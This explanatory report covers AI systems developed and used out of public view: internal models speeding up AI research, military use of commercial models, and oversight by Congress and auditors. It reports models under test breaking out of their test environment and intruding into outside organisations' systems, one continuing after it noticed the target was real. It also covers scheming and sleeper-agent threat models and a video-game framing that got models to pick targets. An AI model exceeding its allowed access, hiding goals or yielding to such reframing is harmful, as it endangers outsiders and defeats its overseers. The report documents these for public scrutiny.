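Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep more of their best systems to themselves. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a system that could do their work might be worth more to its developer than the revenue from selling it. Selling it would also give competitors the same help. They argue that AI will then speed up AI research, that outsiders will lose sight of the progress, and that either the AI systems or the people who control them could gain dangerous power unnoticed.

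They give an example in which better methods currently cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, and AI assistance raises the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 9. The company would then make what was previously a year's progress in six months, because the square root of 9 is 3. It could use the improved system to go faster still.

METR reached a similar figure for Anthropic in 2026 using a different method. It compared benchmark scores from before and after October 2025 and estimated that they had since been rising 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI, and that other reasonable analyses gave estimates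 from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR could not tell whether Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or whether its rivals had tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

Employees reported much larger effects. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were accurate, one might expect the pace of research to have more than doubled, so either employees overestimate the help they get or slower parts of the work, such as waiting for experiments, limit the overall speedup.

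Evidence that AI is driving its own improvement is weaker. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR understood that AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 35% of assignments to launch them. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas for the initial training of GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. AI also showed weak judgment in METR's own tests, where staff found none of the evaluations it designed useful. AI is therefore speeding up research, but people still choose most of the research direction. METR saw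 no major bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data.

### Whether outsiders can see the progress

Progress in AI used to leave physical evidence, because better models needed more chips and larger buildings. Stix and colleagues argue that a company improving its software could advance quickly without either, and that outsiders could not detect the improvement because they would have no access to the model to test it. METR's finding about training computation supports this argument, since someone watching only Anthropic's data centres might have missed the acceleration.

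Anthropic's reports did not give outsiders an accurate picture either. In February 2026 it published an argument that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026) concluded in May that the argument did not adequately support this claim, partly because it relied on a small employee survey. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the report, in which the central estimate was just under two and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

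Anthropic had set 2 as a threshold, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered even though it is trivial as a measurement. Rodriguez explains that the company had planned to take specific steps against theft, and to monitor its internal AI development, by the time its models enabled two years of progress in one. Outsiders who read only the public report would have thought this point was further off than Anthropic privately did.

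METR's assessment is also evidence against the prediction of invisibility, since Anthropic invited METR in, showed it sensitive data and let it publish its main conclusions. OpenAI has published its own figures and favours making such reports compulsory. But both companies acted voluntarily and kept control of the details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

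Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a good reason to withhold a description of a training method but a weaker one to withhold an overall measure of speed, and Anthropic did allow METR to publish its estimate. The public can read that estimate but has to trust METR's judgment of the evidence.

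### Loss of control and the July 2026 incidents

In the scenario that most concerns Stix and colleagues, a company gives an AI system access to code and computing power for a broad task such as improving AI research. The system secretly pursues a goal its developers did not intend, which safety researchers call scheming. Because it helps build its successors and perhaps the software that monitors them, it could entrench itself before anyone noticed. Stix and colleagues write, however, that researchers had seen only some incompetent forms of scheming, in controlled settings.

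Two disclosures in July 2026 provided evidence about unreleased models. OpenAI first announced that two models it was testing had left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says Its AI Models Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests* identifies one as GPT-5.6 Sol and the other as a more capable pre-release model. OpenAI reported three more incidents a few days later.

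Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. On July 30 it disclosed that three of its models, including an internal research model, had entered the systems of three outside organisations. The earliest intrusions happened in April. Neither Anthropic nor the organisations noticed at the time, and two of the three learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic contacted them. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen sensitive information.

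These cases show that a model can affect outsiders before any outsider can use it. A safety check at release would have come too late. A rule that applied only from the start of internal deployment would also have come too late, because a model under test is not yet operational under Kwon and Casper's definition. Pistillo discusses an exception in the European Union's AI Act for testing before release, which leaves room for dispute about incidents like these.

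The incidents also support the claim that developers can overlook what their systems do, as Anthropic did for about three months. They are much weaker evidence of scheming, because the companies had asked the models to attack simulated targets, and Anthropic's models treated the real organisations as part of the exercise. One older model continued after finding evidence that it was on the open internet, while the newer research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic found this encouraging but wanted more tests before drawing a conclusion.

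Anthropic responded by suspending its cyber evaluations on July 23, and OpenAI paused its own testing while it improved security. But Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI's announcement had prompted a search. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, told Reuters he suspected that other leading companies had missed incidents of their own or kept them quiet (*Claude AI hacked three companies during tests*, carried by ARY News, 2026). Outsiders have no way to test his suspicion.

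### Concentration of power

An AI system that did exactly what its users asked could still be dangerous if very few people had access to it. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted use of their company's next model. A traditional coup requires many people, any of whom may refuse to take part or reveal the plan, whereas this group could assign much of the work to AI. The group might begin with ordinary business aims and gradually turn to political ones. Without information about the model, a government would not know it needed to respond.

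No evidence from 2026 shows anyone misusing exclusive access to internal AI systems, but the available data do show that such access could be valuable and that use is uneven. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep advanced coding agents for three months. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. These figures reflect researchers doing their jobs and don't measure misuse.

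The scenario also requires a large lead. At METR's doubling rate, a company two months ahead of a rival would have a model that can do tasks about one and a half times as long, which is far short of what overthrowing a government would take. The lead would have to compound, and the evidence that this would happen is still thin. Employees are another obstacle. In July 2026 more than 1,000 staff at leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support ways of slowing development. But employees can object only to what they know about, and in the case that most worries Stix and colleagues, the company's leaders have told almost nobody. The government's voluntary review would not necessarily help, since companies share models with officials ahead of a planned release.

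### Theft and sabotage

Acharya and Delaney accept that developers need to keep models internal while testing them, but argue that these models are the most attractive targets for foreign spies, because a thief who waits for the release gets a model that is already months old. A stolen system that could automate research would be even more valuable. They suggest that China could combine such a system with its greater capacity to build power plants and might overtake the United States.

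A saboteur might prefer to alter an internal model and leave it in place. Acharya and Delaney cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers built "sleeper agent" models, which passed safety tests but misbehaved under particular conditions. If a company used such a model to help train its successor, the fault could pass to later models. Internal models are especially exposed to tampering because developers change them often and give them access to code.

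The article measures protection on a scale from the research organisation RAND, where level 1 stops amateur hackers and level 5 would withstand the world's most capable attackers. In 2025, Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with level 2. Acharya and Delaney do not expect competition to close this gap. The strictest precautions are expensive and slow down research, so a company that adopts them may fall behind competitors that don't. Some of the work, such as fixing widely used free software, also benefits competitors that contribute nothing.

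In 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers designed models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Neither breach is known to have involved the more serious threat, theft of a leading model's weights, though a successful spy would try to leave no evidence.

The article's main remedy is to tell the US government more about internal models and how companies use and protect them. This supports confidential disclosure, which does little for the public. It would also give spies more people to recruit, because more people would know a company's defences in detail. But an official can learn that a model exists, what it can do and how many employees use it without receiving its weights or training method.

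Acharya and Delaney also suggest that a developer could use the gap to give security firms early access to a new model, so that the firms could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had a tool of similar ability. Anthropic created such a period of early access when it restricted Mythos to approved partners. Other organisations had to rely on those partners to repair the software they shared, and could not use the model early to examine their own.

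## Commercial AI models in classified military work

A developer can watch how its own staff use an unreleased model, but it can't see most of what happens when the US military runs a commercial model on a classified network. The public can't observe either kind of use. Much of what outsiders know about these military arrangements came out in 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) had a dispute over two possible uses of Anthropic's Claude models.

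### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because it was collecting more drone footage than its analysts could watch. Google supplied software that labelled objects in the footage, such as cars, buildings and people. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) notes that such labelling can help operators choose targets for drone strikes. Google did not announce its role, but the technology site Gizmodo revealed it in March 2018, after employees had discussed the project on an internal mailing list. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract.

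The Pentagon continued Maven without Google, and the data company Palantir now operates the Maven Smart System, the military's main platform for organising intelligence. Military work with today's general-purpose models may be less likely to leak than Google's was. Google's engineers had to build something for Maven, so their colleagues heard about it. A developer can now supply a version of a product it already sells, and few of its employees need to know how the military uses it.

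### From contract to classified network

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of how a commercial model gets onto military systems. Judge Rita Lin issued the order in one of Anthropic's lawsuits. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers.

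In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI won agreements with the same ceiling that summer. Besides contracting directly with the Pentagon, a developer may also reach military users through another firm, as Anthropic did by supplying Claude Gov through its partners' platforms. The public usually learns of the award and its maximum value but little about the work.

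The developer also needs a facility clearance to support classified projects. A Pentagon agency granted Anthropic one at the Top Secret level after vetting the company for 18 months. Employees who will see classified material need their own clearances, and officials accredit the computers separately. In June 2025 the government authorised Claude for its most sensitive unclassified data, including controlled unclassified information, but classified data requires further approval.

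A cloud provider or defence contractor then installs a copy of the model in an accredited data centre. Before anyone uses a new Claude model in operations, the cloud provider and the Pentagon test it with prompts that resemble real work. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests and only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

The customer also accepts terms of use. By January 2026 the military terms allowed more than the commercial ones, including analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms. Once the model is in place, the company cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores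 and the monitor cannot block anything. The government offered no evidence to the contrary.

| Stage | What Anthropic can see | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Its own agreements | The award and its maximum value |
| Clearance and accreditation | Its own approvals | That the approvals exist |
| Testing | Feedback and requests from the Pentagon | That tests take place |
| Terms of use | The full terms | The main permissions and prohibitions, through the litigation |
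| Daily use | No prompts or risk scores | Official generalities and leaks |

Under its arrangement, Anthropic knew almost nothing about how its model was used, though it knew a great deal about the model itself. OpenAI, Google and xAI may have negotiated different arrangements.

### GenAI.mil and the classified agreements

The public knows more about the military's unclassified AI service, GenAI.mil. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, which staff may use for sensitive but unclassified data, according to Federal News Network's *CDAO’s Andrew Mapes on accelerating AI adoption departmentwide*. OpenAI signed up in February 2026. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks* reports that OpenAI lifted many of its usual restrictions but kept some safeguards, and that Google and xAI struck similar deals. The Pentagon's more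 than three million staff could use the service.

In September an official told a reporter that he could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil did not let him build agents or connect it to his inbox (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

The Pentagon wanted the same companies on its classified networks, where staff plan missions and select targets. In February 2026 its technology chief, Emil Michael, told executives at a White House meeting that the military wanted AI models at every level of classification. Claude was then the only leading chatbot on classified networks. OpenAI announced its own deal on February 27, the day the Pentagon cut off Anthropic. xAI also reached a deal, according to Outlook Business' *US Military Was Using Anthropic Models as It Bombed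 Iran*. In a memo leaked to The Information, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". Outsiders cannot inspect the system to check his judgment.

The Pentagon also plans to let companies train models on classified data. Until now, a model on a classified network could read a secret document to answer a question, but its weights stayed the same. Under the plan, a copy of the model would learn from material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays MIT Technology Review's interview with a US defence official, the training would take place in accredited data centres and the Pentagon would own the data. Company staff would see the data only in rare cases and with clearance. The Pentagon intends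 to experiment first with unclassified data such as commercial satellite images.

Training on classified data would make military models even harder for outsiders to study. Researchers can currently learn something about a military model by testing its commercial counterpart. The more the military model learns from secret data, the less such tests will reveal about it. The government would probably also have to classify the new weights, because someone might extract the data from them. Even the developer might then be able to examine its own model only through its few employees with security clearances.

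### Anthropic's two refusals

The dispute grew out of talks about GenAI.mil. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but refused to lift its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

Amodei considered Claude too unreliable to run lethal weapons without human control, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

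The Pentagon answered, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), that the military must be able to use technology for all lawful purposes. It also worried that a commander under attack would not have time to wait for a software supplier to respond. Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a prohibition. Judge Lin, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set the Pentagon's general position by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

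The mistrust then grew over one military operation. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in the operation while speaking to a Pentagon software supplier. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the court press articles identifying the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The evidence does not show whether the executive doubted that the use was legal, moral or within Claude's abilities. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to this use of Claude.

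Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he threatened to either designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that the company is both dangerous and indispensable.

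Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the same day that military contractors could not do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract, writing that "we are very close here".

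### Conflicting rulings

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Lin considered the law covering the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national-security system. She suspended the measures in March, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand and had no reasonable basis for calling it a saboteur.

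Visibility was central to that case. In a memorandum, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not reach installed models, the government retreated from this claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivering it, and that the company's hostility in the press made it untrustworthy. Lin answered that the risk of secret alteration applied to any developer's "black box" model, and that the government had not explained why its own tests would miss such a change.

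The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on September 25 under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* says the law covers "any person" who might sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for a 2–1 majority, held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation even if the motive is good. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the disputed contract term, not Anthropic's public advocacy.

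The majority had a sound point about reliability. Anthropic cannot alter a running model, but it chooses what to train into the next one, and a refusal during combat could lead to deaths. But the evidence is thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists it as Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and the disagreement about a military operation. The refusals appear to come from a 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

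Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress wanted to stop hostile sabotage, and that the majority had left contractors to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and being officially labeled a security threat. National Law Review adds that the majority's reading could cover any software firm that can cut off a customer for not paying. An early analysis on the legal site Lawfare had accepted that Claude raised real concerns about vendor reliability but argued that the designation went beyond the law.

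Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. The former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who supported the request, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026). The government opposed it on November 18. By November 20 the court had not decided. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed panels that sided with the executive. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its systems and its contractors' military work, but other federal agencies can use Claude.

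### The removal of Claude

Hegseth's deadline for removing Claude passed in late August. On September 10 Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models and had moved its Maven work "months ago". He said Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. He also called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whoever made it.

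On October 5 a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". The BBC's sources disagreed with Michael about the timing. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MyJoyOnline's reprint of the BBC's report, cites people familiar with the matter who said that the Pentagon had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and who described it as part of Maven. These sources included former officials and contractors, several of them anonymous. No public document settles which account is right. The BBC got the official statement only by asking about what these sources had said.

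Michael made a narrower statement on November 20. When CNBC asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not doing so for "war activities" or "supply chain activities", which left room for other uses. In the same interview, which Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces, he said Anthropic forbade using Claude for weapons development, but RedState's summary of the appeals court's opinion lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic allowed. The public cannot resolve this conflict either without the full terms.

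The government has continued to want some of Anthropic's models. Judge Lin cited news reports from April that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Claude Mythos. On December 1, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic had opened Mythos 5.2 to vetted cybersecurity teams in the US public sector through Amazon's government cloud. Participants in an earlier pilot had reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in four months, though Anthropic did not say how many were serious or how many had been fixed.

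### What officials have confirmed about the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, the day after Trump's order. Within days, two anonymous sources told CBS News that American forces had used Claude in the attack and were still using it (*Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*). Olson's (2026) *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* recounts a Wall Street Journal report that the US command for the Middle East had used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Sources later told the BBC that analysts fed satellite and drone imagery from Maven into Claude and other models to find possible targets, and used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors.

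Officials have confirmed much less. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military said it used such tools and that humans made the final decisions. The military did not name any product. The closest to a confirmation came on March 17 from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products then used in Iran operations. He might never have mentioned their use without the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, since he was explaining how long a replacement would take.

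| Reported use | Basis | Official confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools in the Iran war | Military statement (Fox News) | Yes, without naming a product |
| Anthropic products in Iran operations | Cameron Stanley, paraphrased (Bloomberg) | Yes, without details |
| Claude inside Maven | Anonymous sources (MyJoyOnline); Michael's remarks on moving Maven to other models (Vincent) | Yes, by implication |
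| Claude identifying targets in Iran | Anonymous sources (Olson; MyJoyOnline) | No |
| Claude in the capture of Maduro | Press reports (RedState) | No |

The unconfirmed reports come from several news organisations and agree with one another, so they are probably broadly right. But they do not show how much weight officers gave Claude's suggestions or how often Claude was wrong.

On the first day of the war, an American strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* relays Bloomberg's finding that flawed intelligence, old imagery and overreliance on AI contributed to the strike, and that some staff had depended too heavily on Maven to select targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing showed its software was at fault.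 No published evidence connects Claude to the strike, but officials have not said what Claude did inside Maven, so outsiders cannot rule out a connection.

### Terms of use as a check on secret use

The dispute gives limited support to the view that a company's terms of use are a safeguard where the public cannot look. Anthropic could not see prompts or enforce its prohibitions, so it would have depended on the military to report its own violations. It might also have heard of one from a contractor or a journalist, and the executive's question about the operation shows that such information can get out. But an employee with clearance who discovered a breach could not lawfully tell the public the classified details.

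Training a model to refuse is a stronger check in principle, because it works without anyone at the company watching. In practice, users can often get around it. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, asked leading models to pick out targets in simulated battlefield scenes. The models rarely refused, and when they did, researchers could often get them to comply by describing the scene as a video game. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released months after the Minab strike, marked the school as a target in 69% of trials when the researchers said the images were real. Anthropic called the results unacceptable. They cast doubt on its safeguards, but also support its view that current models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

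Terms of use had the most effect before the military used the model. Because Anthropic would not sign, the Pentagon had to state openly that it wanted no limits beyond the law, and the lawsuits then exposed emails, permitted uses and the limits of what the company knew. These disclosures depended on a company being willing to lose the contract. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and a supplier that quietly accepts "all lawful uses" creates no similar public record.

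### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's supporters argue that only people who answer to voters should decide how the country fights. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it may not keep a private veto over lawful operations once it is embedded in military systems. This objection is serious because nobody elected Amodei, and a military that used four companies' models might have to fight under four sets of rules. Amodei himself said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

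However, declining to supply a product for a particular purpose is different from directing a war. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon remained free to buy from someone else, and it did so within months. Anthropic would have held something like a veto only if no competitor could replace it, which was closer to true in February than in October. A developer also knows things about its model's failures that a general may not, and it can reasonably refuse to sell the model for a task it thinks the model will do badly. If only elected governments may set limits, they must be able to force a company to sell against its judgment, as Hegseth threatened to do.

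The argument from accountability also depends on voters being able to find out what officials do. Hegseth, an appointed official, imposed the "any lawful use" rule by memorandum, and whether a use is lawful may depend on legal advice that the public never sees. Congress and other official bodies can examine some of this in private, but voters cannot judge a targeting system if their government will not describe its role in a war. Democratic control is therefore weakest in the classified work where the Pentagon most relies on that control.

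## Oversight of military and intelligence AI in the United States

Voters cannot inspect classified programmes, so the United States relies on members of some congressional committees, auditors, weapons testers, judges and government lawyers to do it for them. Each of these groups sees at least part of the government's secret work. The law professor Ashley Deeks argues in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box* that AI will make all of these overseers less effective.

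### The double black box

National-security agencies were hard to oversee long before they used AI, because outside overseers depend on the agencies for information. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) summarises a lecture in which Deeks made this point. Members of Congress know mostly what the executive branch tells them. Judges have to wait for someone to bring a case, and they tend to defer to the government in national-security cases. Deeks calls this secrecy one of the two black boxes in the "double black box".

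Secrecy is less of an obstacle inside the agencies. A government lawyer with clearance can read the intelligence behind a proposed strike and question the analyst who wrote it. But if a model picked the target, the model is the other black box, since nobody can say exactly how it reached its answer. According to Patel's review of the book, Deeks expects lawyers to struggle even to trace the data used to train such a model, especially if a contractor trained it.

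Secrecy and the opacity of AI models are worse together than either is alone. Suppose an officer orders a strike on the wrong building. He might refuse to explain himself to the public, but a committee with clearance could formerly have made him give his reasons. If he relied on a model, he may have no reason to offer except that the model rated the building a likely target. Deeks concludes that the executive branch may avoid justifying its decisions, and that it will be harder to establish who was responsible for a mistake. Congress may not know which incidents to investigate, because it won't know how much autonomy a weapon had or whether intelligence officers used AI to produce an important report.

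Deeks gives cyber operations as an example. Software can respond to an attack faster than a person can, so the military has good reason to automate its defences. But two automated systems could turn a small intrusion into an armed conflict before anyone had decided to fight, and Congress would find out afterwards.

Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box* reports that Martin Lederman of Georgetown University questioned whether AI, if it is generally accurate, differs in kind from the secret techniques that intelligence agencies already use. An agency may rely on an informant for years without knowing how he learns things, and judge him by how often he is right. Overseers could likewise judge a model by how often it is wrong, and in what conditions, instead of by how it works. This is a good answer to technical opacity, but only if someone independent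 measures the error rate in realistic conditions.

Software can also leave better records than people do, because it can store every image it receives and every answer it gives, while an analyst may forget why she chose a target. An investigator can rerun the same version of the model on the same image, then alter part of the image and see whether the answer changes. Some mistakes may therefore become easier to reconstruct, contrary to what Deeks's argument suggests. However, the records will still be classified, and they are useful only if somebody keeps them and has time to read them.

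Lederman also said that under the Trump administration, intelligence staff must give the president the intelligence he wants or lose their jobs. Lawyers who expect to be fired for objecting to a programme are a poor check on it, even if they understand it well. Deeks sees a similar problem in Congress, which may have little interest in scrutinising military AI because both parties regard it as essential to competing with China.

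### Congress

Congress controls the Pentagon's budget and can demand reports on almost anything, in secret if necessary. It makes many of these demands in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law. Several concern Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which requires senior officials to review certain weapons unless the department waives the review. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* and on the statutory text and *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, an archive of AI laws.

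| Act for fiscal year | What the Pentagon must tell the defence committees |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Any change to the directive, within 30 days, with the reasons |
| 2025 | Every year until the end of 2029, which lethal autonomous weapons have received approvals or waivers, with dates |
| 2026 | Any waiver under the directive, and information about legal reviews in the yearly report |

These reports tell the members of the armed services and appropriations committees, well over a hundred legislators, which autonomous weapons the military has approved and when it skipped the usual review. An approved weapon is therefore no longer a deep secret to those legislators. But the reports list names and dates, not how often the weapons fail. They may also omit some of the most important systems, such as Maven, which may not count as an autonomous weapon because it helps analysts find targets and a person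 decides whether to strike.

The directive requires commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but Patel points out that it neither defines "appropriate" nor settles who would be responsible if a weapon's use broke the laws of war. Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered an updated directive in June. Congress should learn of the changes within 30 days. The yearly report will continue because the statute covers "any successor document".

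The fiscal 2026 act, the latest Congress has passed, also provides for a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models and a steering committee on the future of AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The House version of the 2027 act, which passed in July, would add a programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would write the rule on human judgment into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon could then no longer drop the rule just by rewriting its directive.

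Neither version had become law by December 3, when the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said that the parties were still negotiating. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reports that Thune hoped to pass the defence act together with a measure to fund the government past December 11. The main dispute, over whether to cut off money for the Iran war, was unrelated to the AI provisions but could still keep them from becoming law.

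Committees can punish officials who ignore them. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) notes that the Senate bill would restrict some officials' travel until they met set objectives. But committees cannot always count on getting the information they need. ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* describes a House bill that would expand the intelligence agencies' access to frontier models and forbid them to conceal financial information from the committees that oversee them. The ban suggests that legislators do not trust the agencies to disclose their finances voluntarily.

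Oversight may become more aggressive in 2027. Democrats will lead both chambers after the November elections and have promised intense scrutiny of the Pentagon, including its contracts, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). That scrutiny would address the lack of interest that worried Deeks, but would do less about the lack of expertise, since few members of Congress or their staff can evaluate a model.

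### Auditors and inspectors general

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its staff can examine classified records and publish whatever is not secret, so it is one of the few official bodies that can inform both legislators and the public about military AI. On October 14, 2026, the GAO published a report on the Pentagon's efforts to use AI responsibly.

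In a 2021 memo, the Pentagon set out six principles for AI, covering areas such as oversight, testing and monitoring, and it assigned its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to put them into practice. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the office had filled only three of the ten posts authorised for this work. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan were unfinished. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four parts of the department told the Government Accountability Office that more collaboration could have eased problems they faced during this time. The office said it had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI.

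GAO also surveyed officials responsible for ten AI projects, including systems that identify targets and process surveillance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the six principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The last answer weakens the argument that AI will be easier to oversee because it leaves good records.

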